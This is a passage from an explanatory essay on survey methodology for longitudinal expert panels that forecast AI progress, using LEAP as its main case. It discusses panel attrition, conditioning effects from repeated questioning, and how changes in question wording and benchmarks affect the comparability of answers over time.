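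If the least confident experts leave, the panel can appear much surer about the future of work even though no individual has become surer. Suppose the 60 stayers in the opening example always give ranges 10 points wide and the 40 leavers gave ranges 30 points wide. The average width falls from 18 to 10 points when the leavers go. Analysts should therefore compare the width of each person's range across waves, as well as her central forecast.

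Even panelists who leave because they are busy can bias the trend, since busyness can be related to opinion. Staff at AI companies are probably busiest around a major release, when they also have the most reason to revise their forecasts. If they skip that month's survey, the panel's average will react too slowly to the release. A professor who misses a wave because of exams is less of a problem, since exam dates don't depend on what happens in AI.

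Bright Line Watch's frequent respondents were no more pessimistic about American democracy than people who answered once or twice, which suggests that participation need not depend on opinion. LEAP's organizers could make a similar check by publishing the Wave 1 forecasts of experts who missed Wave 8. The experts who completed both waves averaged 7.86 on the Technological Richter Scale in Wave 1. A similar Wave 1 average among the missing experts would suggest that dropout did not depend on earlier answers, but it could still have depended on how experts' views changed after Wave 1.

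### Correcting for dropout

The simplest correction is to compare only the panelists who answered in both rounds. This gives the exact change for the people who stayed. Applying it to the original panel assumes that those who left would have changed their forecasts by the same amount on average, even if they started from a different level.

One can check how wrong that assumption would have to be to overturn a finding. In LEAP, matched experts' forecasts rose by an average of 0.20 levels between Waves 1 and 8. At least 204 of the 264 returning panelists were experts, and Wave 1 had at most 339 experts, so up to 135 were missing. If the missing experts' forecasts had not changed, the average rise across all experts would still have been about 0.12 levels. To cancel the rise, their forecasts would have had to fall by at least 0.30 levels on average while the returning experts' forecasts rose,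 which is possible but would need an explanation.

A second method is to give extra weight to the stayers who most resemble the leavers. Each person's weight is

1 / estimated chance of staying.

In the opening example, 20 of the 50 low forecasters stayed, a chance of 40%, so each of them gets a weight of 2.5. Of the high forecasters, 40 of 50 stayed, a chance of 80%, so each gets a weight of 1.25. The weighted average is

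(20 × 2.5 × 10 + 40 × 1.25 × 50) / 100 = 30%,

which is what the full panel said in the first wave. The false rise disappears, at the price of some precision. With these unequal weights, the 60 answers are about as informative as 53 equally weighted ones.

This weighting works if people who left would now give the same answers, on average, as stayers with the same earlier answers and other recorded traits. It fails if the 30 low forecasters changed their minds before leaving. The weighted average would still be 30%, although the original panel's average had risen to 39%, so an analyst who saw only the weighted series would conclude that opinion had not changed.

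When more than one trait matters, analysts need a statistical model of who stays. Kolenikov, Dutwin and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Future Participation in AmeriSpeak Panel*, used a Bayesian model to predict participation in a large US household panel. They treated dissatisfaction as a possible sign that a panelist would soon participate less or leave. Organizers of an AI panel could easily ask members how worthwhile they found each survey. But if satisfaction predicts who leaves and is unrelated to members' views on AI, using it in the weights will add noise without removing bias. Its main use would be to identify members to contact before they quit.

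Organizers can also recruit a refreshment sample, but it helps with the trend only if the newcomers answer at least one wave alongside the veterans. Suppose the average answer among 60 veterans rises from 30% to 34%, and 40 newcomers join with an average of 28%. The pooled average is 31.6%, an apparent rise of 1.6 points, although the veterans' average rose by 4. Analysts can see the six-point gap between the groups in the wave they both answered, and can keep it out of the trend by measuring each person's change only from her own first answer.

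A refreshment sample can also show how the original panel would have answered without dropout, but only if newcomers come from the same population and join for the same reasons. Newcomers recruited from 2028 conference papers may hold different opinions because the field has changed since 2025, even if the people who left were typical of experts in 2025. The 2025 lists are therefore a better source of replacements. If the organizer wants to know what current experts think, a new list is better, and the two samples should then have separate trend lines. Veterans may also answer differently from newcomers because they have been asked the same questions before, which complicates the comparison.

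Replacing panelists is a lot of work. At the 7% participation rate of LEAP's original lists, finding 100 new experts would take more than 1,400 invitations, and the organizers have already approached most of the obvious candidates.

The most cautious approach is to calculate the lowest and highest averages the full panel could have, whatever the leavers now think. Suppose 60% of a panel remains, and those who remain give an average forecast of 40%. If every leaver would now say 0%, the full panel's average is 0.6 × 40, or 24%. If every leaver would say 100%, it is 24 + 40, or 64%. This assumes only that forecasts lie between 0 and 100%. The range is as wide as the share of people missing, here 40 points, and a larger panel won't narrow it if the same proportion leaves.

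Such a range is usually too wide to show whether the trend is up or down. In the opening example, the full panel averaged 30% in the first wave, so a range of 24 to 64% allows for a small fall or a large rise. Analysts can narrow the range by stating how far they think the leavers might have moved. The leavers averaged 20% in the first wave. If their average has since changed by no more than five points in either direction, it is now between 15 and 25%, and the full panel's average is between 30 and 34%. A reader who thinks the leavers may have become much more skeptical can reject that limit and see which conclusion depends on it.

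Medians have tighter limits, because a few extreme answers can't move them far. With 40% of the panel missing, the full panel's median must lie between roughly the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the stayers' answers. But if half or more of the panel leaves, the stayers' answers no longer limit the median.

### Keeping people on the panel

All of these corrections work better when fewer people leave. Some panelists drop out because the organizers can no longer find them. NIMLAS (2026), a review of research on attrition, describes this problem among people who move frequently, are homeless or enter a nursing home. It has a separate category for "locating" strategies, in which researchers contact participants between waves only to keep their contact details up to date. AI experts are easier to find, but they change jobs often, and a work email address may stop working on the day they leave. Organizers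 should ask for a personal email address at enrollment and check regularly that it still works.

LEAP's figures don't show how well pay works as an incentive. At the median completion time, its experts earn about $227 an hour, its superforecasters about $56 and members of the public about $17. Yet between Waves 2 and 3, completions fell slightly more among experts than in either of the other groups. But an hour of an expert's time is also worth more, and the public group had probably lost more of its members a month earlier, so comparing the groups can't show what a raise would do within any of them. The organizers could test this among experts by offering a randomly chosen half of them a bonus.

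The timing of payments may matter as much as the amount. LEAP pays by the survey, so panelists lose no more money by skipping one with a repeated question than by skipping any other, even though the yearly repetitions are by far the most valuable for tracking the trend. A bonus for answering the same question a second, third and fourth time would reward the continuity the panel depends on, provided it is paid regardless of what people answer.

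Accuracy prizes can encourage panelists to stop participating. If organizers awarded a prize for the best average score, a panelist in the lead could protect her position by skipping the next survey. Murphy and colleagues avoid this by ensuring that answering another question never reduces anyone's chance of winning. People who join late have a chance in proportion to the share of questions they answer, so they also have a reason to take part.

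When someone decides to leave anyway, the organizers can still ask her to complete a short exit survey containing only the repeated questions. This would provide some evidence about opinions that would otherwise go unrecorded. The organizers could send the same survey to people who have missed several waves. If 20 of the 40 leavers in the opening example answered it during the second wave, the worst-case range for the full panel's average would shrink from 40 points to 20.

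## Experiments on repeated questioning: how answering changes later answers

Panel conditioning, the influence of earlier waves on later answers, can also change what people do. Hillygus and Snell cite a study of the 1964 US election that estimated that a pre-election interview raised the share of people who later reported voting by seven percentage points.

Suppose an expert said last year that AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030. Taking part last year could affect her answer this year in four ways.

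| Mechanism | What she does | This year's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the subject | Reads about AI at work because she knows the question will return | She now believes 25% and reports it |
| Learning the questionnaire | Realizes she had confused the median with the most likely value | She believes the same as before but reports it correctly |
| Wanting to look consistent | Believes 30% but doesn't want to seem erratic | She reports 22% |
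| Anchoring on her last number | Starts from 18% and stops adjusting too early | She believes 22% and reports it |

An expert who wants to look consistent and one who anchors on her earlier answer can both report 22%, and an analyst would see self-anchoring in both cases. Accuracy prizes should weaken the wish to look consistent, but they do little for an expert who hasn't noticed that her earlier answer is limiting how far she revises her estimate.

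### What repeated interviews did to inflation forecasts

The best evidence on conditioning in forecasts comes from households. *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations* (Kim and Binder, 2023) uses a monthly online survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The survey has about 1,300 participants, around 150 of whom are new each month, and each person can take part up to 12 times in a row. New and experienced participants therefore answer the same questions about the same economy each month. Kim and Binder compared their answers from June 2013 to October 2020, adjusting for the date and for lasting differences between people. They limited the main analysis to people who completed all 12 surveys, so that dropout couldn't explain the result.

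After one interview, participants' forecasts of inflation over the next year were 1.2 percentage points lower. By the twelfth, they were 2.6 points lower, and participants' uncertainty had fallen by 34%. People who skipped interviews or left early showed similar effects. Gautier and Montornès (2025), in *Measuring Households' Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area*, found nearly the same pattern in more than 950,000 answers from 11 countries, where forecasts were about 2 points lower after a year and then leveled off. Neither study assigned people to interviews at random, but the month someone joins probably has little to do with their views, so comparing people who joined at different times is a fairly good substitute for an experiment.

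Kim and Binder think most of the change comes from learning. Consumers usually overestimate inflation, and a participant who expects the question again may look up the official figure or notice when the news mentions it. The quarter of participants who were most uncertain at the start lowered their inflation forecasts by about 2.2 points after a single interview. Forecasts of their own earnings, which people already follow closely, changed much less. Accuracy also improved. Mitchell, Shiroff and Braitsch (2026) confirm this in *Practice makes perfect* for both single forecasts and probability distributions.

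Learning how to fill in the questionnaire could also produce much of this pattern. If beginners' mistakes mostly make their answers too high, practice will lower the average even though nobody's beliefs have changed. Veterans who have learned about inflation no longer represent people who have never been interviewed, but if they have only learned to fill in the form, their answers are the better record of what the public believes. Kim and Binder think learning about inflation is the more likely explanation, because the gap between beginners and veterans varies with economic events, but they can't rule out reporting errors.

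Participants also learn from the form. They first give a single forecast and then spread 100% across printed intervals, which run from below −12% to above 12% and are narrowest near zero. Almost a third of beginners gave a single forecast beyond ±12%. Their answers on the intervals then implied much lower inflation, apparently because they took the printed range as a hint. Veterans' distributions averaged only about half a point lower than beginners', so some of the learning had probably happened during the first interview.

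Practice can also make people careless. In the European survey, experienced participants were more likely to answer that prices would stay the same, and they used fewer intervals, both of which save time. Gautier and Montornès found that forecast errors shrank by only about half as much as the forecasts fell, and concluded that better forecasting explains about half of the effect. That split is rough because inflation swung widely between 2020 and 2024, and a participant who had learned to give lower forecasts would have been further from the truth just before a surge.

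Conditioning distorts a trend only if its effect differs between waves. Continually replacing some of a survey's members helps by keeping the mix of beginners and veterans fairly stable, but the effect still varies with the news. When the oil price halved between July 2014 and February 2015, beginners' inflation forecasts responded about 50% more strongly to gasoline prices than those of the most experienced participants. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, beginners expected inflation of 11.5%, while everyone else expected 2.4%.

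A panel that starts all at once has a further problem. The European survey began in 2020 with nothing but beginners, and its average forecast drifted down over the first year as they gained experience. LEAP also started with nothing but beginners, so its comparison of Waves 1 and 8 covers the months when conditioning was probably growing fastest. The public's answers offer some reassurance. Members of the public presumably had the most to learn, yet their rating of AI's impact rose less than the experts' did. If taking part were enough to raise the ratings, one would expect the opposite order. (Their practice in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier studies may have left them less to learn than ordinary beginners, however.)

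### What carries over to experts

People who already follow a subject should learn less from being asked about it. Gautier and Montornès classed households as attentive if, when they joined, their estimate of current inflation was within two percentage points of the official figure. These households, the closest thing in the survey to experts, showed almost no conditioning, while the others' forecasts fell by about 3 points within six months. Some of this difference would appear even without conditioning, because people who start with a wild guess tend to give a more ordinary answer the next time.

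Kim and Binder also analyzed a quarterly survey of company executives, whose inflation forecasts were only 0.20 to 0.33 points lower after six months, compared with about 2.2 points for households in the monthly survey. Executives may know more, but they also had longer to forget the questions between interviews. The length of that gap seems to matter by itself. The University of Michigan interviews consumers twice, six months apart, and repeat participants' forecasts average 0.3 points below those of first-time participants, compared with 1.2 points after one interview in the monthly survey. Hillygus and Snell likewise report that conditioning is more common when interviews are a month or less apart.

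For an AI panel, this suggests that a machine-learning researcher won't learn much about benchmarks from being asked about them. But LEAP also asks her about cybercrime and democratic backsliding, where she may know little more than an attentive member of the public and could learn a lot by taking part. AI experts have generally expected slower progress than occurred, so learning would probably raise their forecasts, and readers could mistake the rise for a reaction to new events. Analysts could look for this by comparing revisions on questions inside and outside each expert's field. LEAP surveys its panel monthly and repeats questions yearly, which also makes learning more likely than anchoring.

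Professionals may need practice with the form too. In *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, Clements (2021) compared newcomers with experienced members of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1991 and 2014. Newcomers' probability distributions for inflation were less accurate, especially when he allowed them several surveys to learn. He found no such difference for GDP growth. Since the form asks for the same kind of distribution for both, trouble with the form can't be the whole explanation. The evidence is also limited, because on average only 1.4 people joined per survey.

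Experts could care more than households about looking consistent. An economist who has told newspapers that AI will barely affect employment may be reluctant to contradict that, even on an anonymous form.

### When small revisions are skill and when they are inertia

The size of a revision can't show whether an expert revised correctly. An expert who moves from 18% to 20% has revised correctly if the new evidence supports 20%, but far too little if it supports 30%.

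In forecasting tournaments, small revisions are a sign of accuracy. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2015 without seeing one another's answers. The 481 questions stayed open for a median of 81 days, and participants could update their forecasts at any time. The researchers measured each person's updating habits on half of their questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a particular question couldn't create a link between the two. They measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2, where someone who always says 50% gets 0.5.

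| Updating habit | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

Forecasters who made small updates were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so their updates were small mostly because they had less to correct. Advising people to make smaller updates therefore wouldn't make them more accurate. Frequent updaters started out no more accurate than others but ended up more accurate, and they also followed more links to news stories.

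Atanasov and colleagues checked this by rescaling everyone's updates and rescoring the final forecasts. Shrinking the updates by 30% made scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% made scores about 0.3% better. Larger updates would have improved scores for 65% of forecasters, compared with 25% for smaller updates. So most forecasters updated slightly too little, even where small updates were a mark of skill.

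People who often re-entered their previous forecast were also a little less accurate. The difference was small (about 0.37 for frequent confirmers and 0.35 for rare ones) and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. An organizer shouldn't assume that a panelist who repeats last year's number has stopped thinking.

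Professional economists show clearer signs of inertia. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, examined 14 variables in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. They split each revision into a part explained by newly published statistics, a part explained by the forecaster's earlier forecast, and a remainder. If forecasters use their information well, none of these parts should predict the eventual error. But forecasters stayed too close to their earlier forecasts for every variable and at every horizon. They also overreacted to the remainder, which the researchers interpret as private information.

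Adam and colleagues attribute both errors to overconfidence. In their model, forecasters act as if the noise in their private information were between a half and a fifth of its true size. They therefore trust this quarter's private evidence too much, and also last quarter's forecast, which rests on earlier private evidence. This is different from anchoring on a remembered answer. If overconfidence is the cause, hiding a panelist's old answer won't help, because she will still put too much trust in the research behind it.

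Bürgi and Ortiz (2026) found in *Overreaction through anchoring* that professional forecasters who revise one quarter partly offset the change in other quarters of the same year, which keeps the quarters in line with their annual forecast. An AI expert on a panel who is surprised by fast adoption might similarly raise her forecast for 2027 but lower the growth she expects afterwards, leaving her 2030 forecast unchanged. She might have a good reason, such as believing that employers had merely bought early. Her written explanation would help show whether she did.

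The tournament and the yearly panel also differ in how much news arrives between answers. A forecaster who moves one point a month in unrelated directions will typically end the year about 3.5 points (√12) from where she started. If every month's news points the same way, she will end it 12 points away. So a panelist who moves one point in a whole year isn't copying the successful forecasters' habit. Atanasov and colleagues also caution that their result may not hold where large shifts are far more common.

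Several kinds of data would help tell skill from inertia. Once outcomes are known, analysts can rescale the revisions, as Atanasov and colleagues did, to see whether larger ones would have been more accurate. Before then, they can compare how the same expert responds to strong and weak news. A skilled forecaster should move little after a minor product announcement and a lot after a large survey shows that adoption has doubled, while someone stuck on her old number will move little both times. The regression tests described earlier can also help, but analysts need to run them on individual answers because, as Bordalo and colleagues showed, an average forecast can move slowly while individual forecasters overreact.

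### What to show panelists

Organizers can influence how earlier answers affect later ones through what they show on the screen. Survey researchers have most experience with showing people their previous answer, a practice called dependent interviewing. It came into use because people describe the same situation differently from one interview to the next. Hillygus and Snell cite an estimate that such errors made up two-thirds to three-quarters of the changes a monthly labor survey recorded in some employment statistics. Showing the previous answer reduces false changes and saves time, but it may also hide real changes, since people can simply agree that the old answer still holds.

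That trade-off is reasonable for someone's occupation, which seldom changes from month to month, but less so for forecasts, which are supposed to change. A panel could instead ask for the new forecast first, then show the old one and ask about any large difference. An expert who meant 18% but typed 81% could correct the slip, and another could explain why she had changed her mind. The organizers should store the new forecast as given before and after seeing the old one, and use the first version for the trend unless the panelist reports a mistake.

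Showing experts the group's answer, as a real-time Delphi does, can alert them that they have misread the question, but it also pulls their forecasts toward the displayed median. In *Determinants of Professional Forecasting*, Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (2025) tested this directly through an experiment in a monthly German survey of financial-market experts. They gave participants information about their peers' forecasts of GDP growth.

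A baseline figure, such as the current share of AI-assisted work hours, prevents a different error. Two experts who both expect the share to triple will give very different forecasts if one thinks it is 4% today and the other 10%. A baseline would also give beginners a fact that veterans may have looked up, which should narrow the gap between them. But a wrong figure can bias everyone's forecast in the same direction, as may have happened with LEAP's outdated 2%. A baseline also doesn't eliminate self-anchoring. The organizers of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters print the latest official figures beside the boxes for the forecasts, and Adam and colleagues still found the anchoring described above. Since every forecaster saw those figures, the study can't show whether anchoring would have been worse without them.

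Accuracy scores could correct overconfidence, because a forecaster who trusts her private information too much would see how often it was wrong. All the participants in Atanasov and colleagues' study could check their scores and ranks throughout the season, so the study doesn't show what effect this feedback had.

Experts can also draw the wrong conclusion from their scores. Suppose a well-calibrated expert gives a 70% chance to each of ten independent events. There is a 15% chance that five or fewer happen, which may lead her to conclude that she is overconfident. Similarly, a panel that has underestimated a year of benchmark results might raise all its forecasts, including those about employment in 2040. The trend would look the same whether this was sensible learning or an overcorrection. Organizers who want to give feedback should therefore give it to a random half of the panel first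 and compare the two halves' long-term forecasts.

### Measuring conditioning with a fresh group

The simplest check is to ask people who have never answered before. *What's happening with inflation expectations* (2025) uses only first-time respondents from the New York Fed's survey, on the grounds that later answers no longer represent the public. Kim and Binder suggest inviting more new participants in each wave and asking only some of them to return, so that analysts could study first-time respondents, repeat respondents, or both.

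Newcomers who join in a later year may differ from veterans for reasons unrelated to experience. Organizers can avoid this by recruiting everyone at the start and choosing at random who begins when. Suppose 600 experts agree in 2025 to join a panel, and the organizers divide them randomly into three groups of 200. The "repeat" group takes every monthly survey and forecasts AI-assisted work hours in 2025 and again in 2027. The "new question" group takes the same surveys but doesn't see the work-hours question until 2027. The "new panelist" group takes no surveys until 2027.

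| Group | 2025 average | 2027 average |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 18% | 22% |
| New question | not asked | 27% |
| New panelist | not asked | 26% |

An ordinary panel would have only the top row and would report a rise of four points. Because the organizers chose the groups at random, the new panelists would also have averaged about 18% in 2025, so without earlier surveys the rise would have been about eight points. The total effect of conditioning is 22 − 26, or −4 points, which hides about half the rise.

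The middle row helps separate the mechanisms. Taking monthly surveys on other questions raised forecasts by 1 point (27 − 26), perhaps because those experts had learned more about AI. Having answered this question before lowered them by 5 points (27 − 22), which anchoring or a wish to look consistent could explain. Separating those two explanations would take another experiment, such as offering larger accuracy prizes to a random half of the repeat group. If the prizes made people revise more, they had probably been holding back revisions to look consistent.

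The comparison measures how much earlier participation changed the answers, but not whether it improved them. Veterans may have noticed something that newcomers missed, so the new panelists' 26% isn't necessarily the better forecast. Only the outcome in 2030 can settle that.

Dropout can bias comparisons with the waiting group, because the people who quit two years of monthly surveys may differ from those who drop out while waiting. The repeat and new-question groups have almost the same workload, so they should lose similar people, which makes the comparison between them more reliable.

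It is still imprecise, because with the standard deviation of 20 points assumed earlier, the difference between two groups of 200 has a standard error of 2 points. The five-point effect is statistically significant, but the one-point effect is not. The repeat group's four-point rise has a standard error of only about 0.9 at the earlier correlation of 0.8, so an ordinary panel would give a precise estimate that is half the true change. Detecting a one-point conditioning effect on a single question 80% of the time would take nearly 6,300 experts per group.

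Organizers can detect much smaller effects by using many questions. For each question they plan to repeat, they can draw a new random half of the panel to answer it in the first wave and have everyone answer it in the later one. In the later wave, each expert then answers some questions for the second time and others for the first. Both halves see the same news, and the organizers draw them separately for each question, so chance differences between the halves on one question are almost independent of those on the next. With 20 questions and 200 people in each half, the standard error of the average effect falls to about 0.45 points, enough to detect an average of about 1.3 points. Organizers have to score the effects as movement toward or away from the earlier average, because otherwise anchoring on a rising forecast would cancel out anchoring on a falling one. The drawback is that only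 half the panel answers each question in both waves.

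## Question wording over time: keeping the answers comparable

These comparisons all assume that a question means the same thing in every wave. Hillygus and Snell quote a rule of survey research, that the "way to measure change is not to change the measure", but they give cases where researchers couldn't follow it forever. The US Census Bureau kept the word "Negro" among its racial categories for nearly a century before dropping it in 2013. Pollsters ask about a generic Democrat and Republican until the parties choose their candidates, and then have to ask about those candidates.

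An AI panel can face this problem within a year or two. If the organizers keep the wording, experts may start to read it differently. If the organizers change it, part of the next change in the answers will come from the new wording, and the organizers won't know how much.

Question wording can have a large effect on the answers. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the form of the question. Their questions about tasks and occupations produced dates decades apart. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, cites a more extreme case from a 2023 survey by the institute. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered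 as "1 in X" next to examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. One of LEAP's organizers replied that very small probabilities are a special difficulty. That is probably true, but a wording effect of only two points could still be mistaken for a year or two of slow change.

### Benchmarks that fill up and baselines that move

LEAP asked panelists what score AI would reach by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems like those a mathematics PhD student might spend several days solving. Murphy and colleagues call the benchmark saturated once AI scores 90% on its first three tiers of difficulty. According to Todd, models had reached 94% by September 2026.

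If LEAP repeated the question now, almost everyone would answer close to 100%. A panelist who expects AI to transform mathematics would give nearly the same number as one who expects it to stall tomorrow. The organizers could switch to harder problems, but the average might then fall from 98% to 40% even if no one had become more pessimistic.

Analysts can also make a series inconsistent by changing how they count answers, even if the question stays the same. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of experts expected saturation by 2030. That figure is the average of the share who answered "90% or more" and the share who answered "more than 90%", which differ because forecasters like round numbers. An analyst who later used only one of these shares would get a different result from the same answers.

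METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete has no fixed maximum. Its update during Wave 8 added a new model, which changes the record but not how it is measured. If METR replaced some of its tasks, the scores of old models could also change, and earlier forecasts would refer to a measure that no longer existed. Organizers should therefore name the version they mean and decide in advance what to do if METR stops publishing it.

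Researchers can also correct a figure that panelists have already used. They changed LEAP's baseline for AI-assisted work hours in November 2024 from 2% to a range of 1.6 to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, whose participants saw a range of 1.3 to 5.4% for the same month.

Murphy and colleagues summarize the median forecast as 18% by 2030, up from 4.1%, slightly more than a fourfold increase. But the experts who entered 18% had been shown 2%, not the corrected figure of 4.1%, so they were forecasting a ninefold increase. What they would have entered if shown 4.1% depends on how they arrived at 18%.

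| How the expert reasoned | Forecast beside 2% | Forecast beside 4.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Picked a plausible level for 2030 | 18% | 18% |
| Added 16 points to the current share | 18% | 20% |
| Multiplied the current share by nine | 18% | 37% |

If LEAP repeats the question with the corrected baseline, the median could be anywhere from 18% to 37% even if the experts' outlook hasn't changed. Their written explanations should help, since experts who multiplied will often have said so.

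Some sources could change without much notice. LEAP also asks what figure the website Our World in Data will report for global private investment in AI. Murphy and colleagues quote the site's warning that its source doesn't fully disclose what it includes, and that the figures may leave out data centers, chip production and spending by publicly traded companies. Asking what the site will report makes the question easy to score, but if the source began to count data centers, the reported figure would jump, and forecasters who had judged investment correctly would appear to have forecast too low.

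### Misread questions and drifting concepts

Murphy and colleagues dropped one of LEAP's early questions, on the use of AI during school lessons, because many panelists had misinterpreted it. LEAP had asked it only once, so no trend was lost. If they had discovered the problem after four yearly waves, they would have lost four years of data.

Karger and colleagues found a smaller error in their own survey. The question asked what share of US wealth the richest 10% of *individuals* would own, but the explanation below it referred to *households*. If they repeated the survey, they would have to either keep wording they know is wrong or correct it and risk making the new answers less comparable with the old ones. Correcting it would probably do little harm, because the current figure shown to respondents was also for households. They could test this by giving each version to a random half of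 the respondents.

A concept can drift even when everyone reads the words carefully. In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 performance.
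- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

A footnote to the same article describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could beat nine professionals out of ten and still lose to the best, so AGI could arrive years earlier under one description than the other. LEAP's scenarios of AI progress use a stricter cost limit, under which AI counts as capable of a task only if it costs no more than a human professional's salary for the same working time. Panelists who move between these questions, and readers who see only the summaries, can easily apply the wrong definition.

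The meaning of "AI-assisted" is no more stable. Murphy and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than half of Americans say they use AI products, although 99% use tools that contain AI, such as navigation apps, every week. Estimates based on workers' own reports therefore depend on what workers recognize as AI. As suppliers build AI into ordinary office software, workers may stop thinking of it as AI, and the reported share could level off while actual use keeps growing.

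The measure also goes wrong when AI replaces people instead of helping them. Suppose people work 100 hours, 30 of them with AI assistance, and AI then takes over 20 of the assisted hours completely. People now work 80 hours, 10 of them assisted, so the assisted share has fallen from 30% to 12.5% because AI is doing more. An expert who foresees this should give a low forecast for 2040, and readers would mistake her for a skeptic, which would be a serious error on a panel meant to detect a loss of human influence.

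### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours in 2025. It can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help.

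Bouchard objected in November 2025 that even the slow scenario was close to AGI, which left no suitable option for people who expected little progress. The description might also raise everyone's idea of normal progress. As evidence that the bar was high, Bouchard noted that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until 2032. The comparison is loose, because the robots in the slow scenario are neither reliable nor general.

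One of LEAP's organizers answered that panelists were choosing the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Some panelists had said that AI had already reached the slow scenario, and Murphy and colleagues describe it as a plateau close to current capabilities. So experts who seemed to disagree about 2030 may have been disagreeing about what AI could do in 2025.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, defended the question by noting that experts had given the slow scenario only 28%, so they evidently didn't find it a very high bar. Bouchard replied that one could have explained away a result of 95% just as easily, and that only a comparison of two versions could reveal a wording effect. Bouchard is right, and the organizers could make such a comparison by showing a random half of the panel a fourth scenario, in which progress stalls, and seeing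 whether the weight on rapid progress changes. Because the series runs to 2030, they should also worry about the top of the scale. Once the feats in the rapid scenario look ordinary, nearly everyone will choose it, and the question will saturate as FrontierMath did.

Bouchard also objected to how the institute interpreted the answers. LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The institute reported the average answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Bouchard compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

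In December 2025, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two can be. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has probability *p*. If it happens, she expects a share *a* of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, she expects a share *b* to choose "rapid" anyway. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects:

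forecast share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

With *p* = 23%, *a* = 85% and *b* = 20%, numbers close to titotal's, she should answer 35%. If LEAP scored by absolute error, her best answer would be the median share, 20%. The forecast share is guaranteed to equal her probability only if she expects the whole panel to vote correctly (*a* = 100% and *b* = 0%).

The calculation also works in reverse. An expert who answers 23% and expects the 85% and 20% above must give rapid progress only about a 5% chance. If she instead expects 95% and 5%, she must give it a 20% chance. LEAP didn't ask for *a* and *b*, so nobody can recover *p* from the answers.

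Panelists also probably did not do this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, and the instructions were to select the scenario that "best represents your views", which invites a direct answer. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted that he had misread the question as being about the chance that a scenario would win the most votes.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report, replacing the sentence about a 23% chance with a statement that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's organizers, argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report. But the correction changed only the description of the answers, which still mix replies to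 at least two questions in unknown proportions. Clearer wording in a later wave could therefore move the average even if the experts' views stayed the same.

Karger and colleagues give a hint of how much wording may matter. They used similar scenarios in their survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports the answers as probabilities that a scenario will most closely match the world in 2030. Their median economist gave rapid progress 10% and slow progress 40%. In LEAP's February 2026 wave, the median economist gave rapid progress 20% and slow progress 25%. Karger and colleagues suggest that differences in the samples or the timing may explain the gap.

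If LEAP was still asking about votes in February, the wording could also have contributed. Experts who expect some of the panel to misjudge events should forecast more votes for an unlikely scenario than its probability warrants, which fits the higher figure for rapid progress. This doesn't explain the lower figure for slow progress, unless the experts also expected the panel to lean toward seeing rapid change. The public's median for rapid progress was almost the same in both surveys (19 and 20%), so wording is probably not the only cause.

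### When the panel settles its own questions

The scenario question uses intersubjective resolution, in which a panel's later opinion decides the outcome. This lets the organizers score forecasts even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true.

Karger also argued that asking panelists about their peers separates their own views from the panel's. The organizers can then reward even a stubborn panelist, who will call progress rapid whatever happens, for judging the panel's view correctly. A commenter on titotal's article added that people sometimes answer more honestly about others than about themselves.

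titotal replied that one number can't separate the two views. An expert who forecasts 50% may think that rapid progress is a coin toss and the panel will judge it perfectly, or that the panel will vote at random. titotal therefore proposed asking for three things:

- the expert's own probability for each scenario;
- the chance that each scenario will get the most votes;
- the share of the panel that will agree with her if a given scenario happens.

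Organizers can score answers to the last two questions, but readers most want the answer to the first. In a series, the extra questions would also show whether experts revised their answers because they had changed their view of AI or their view of the panel.

LEAP's AGI question depends even more on the panel's vote. In Wave 8, panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this to happen. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, if it happens, a date of 2050.

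The answer depends on who is still on the panel. Suppose 135 of 300 panelists, or 45%, think AGI exists. Over the next year 80 people leave, 60 of them doubters and 20 believers. That leaves 220 panelists, of whom 115, or 52%, are believers. AGI now exists by the panel's rule, although no system has improved and nobody has changed their mind.

A composition effect matters most when opinion moves slowly. If agreement rises by two points a year, an effect of seven points shifts the date of "AGI" by three and a half years. It hardly matters if agreement jumps from 20% to 80% after one dramatic release.

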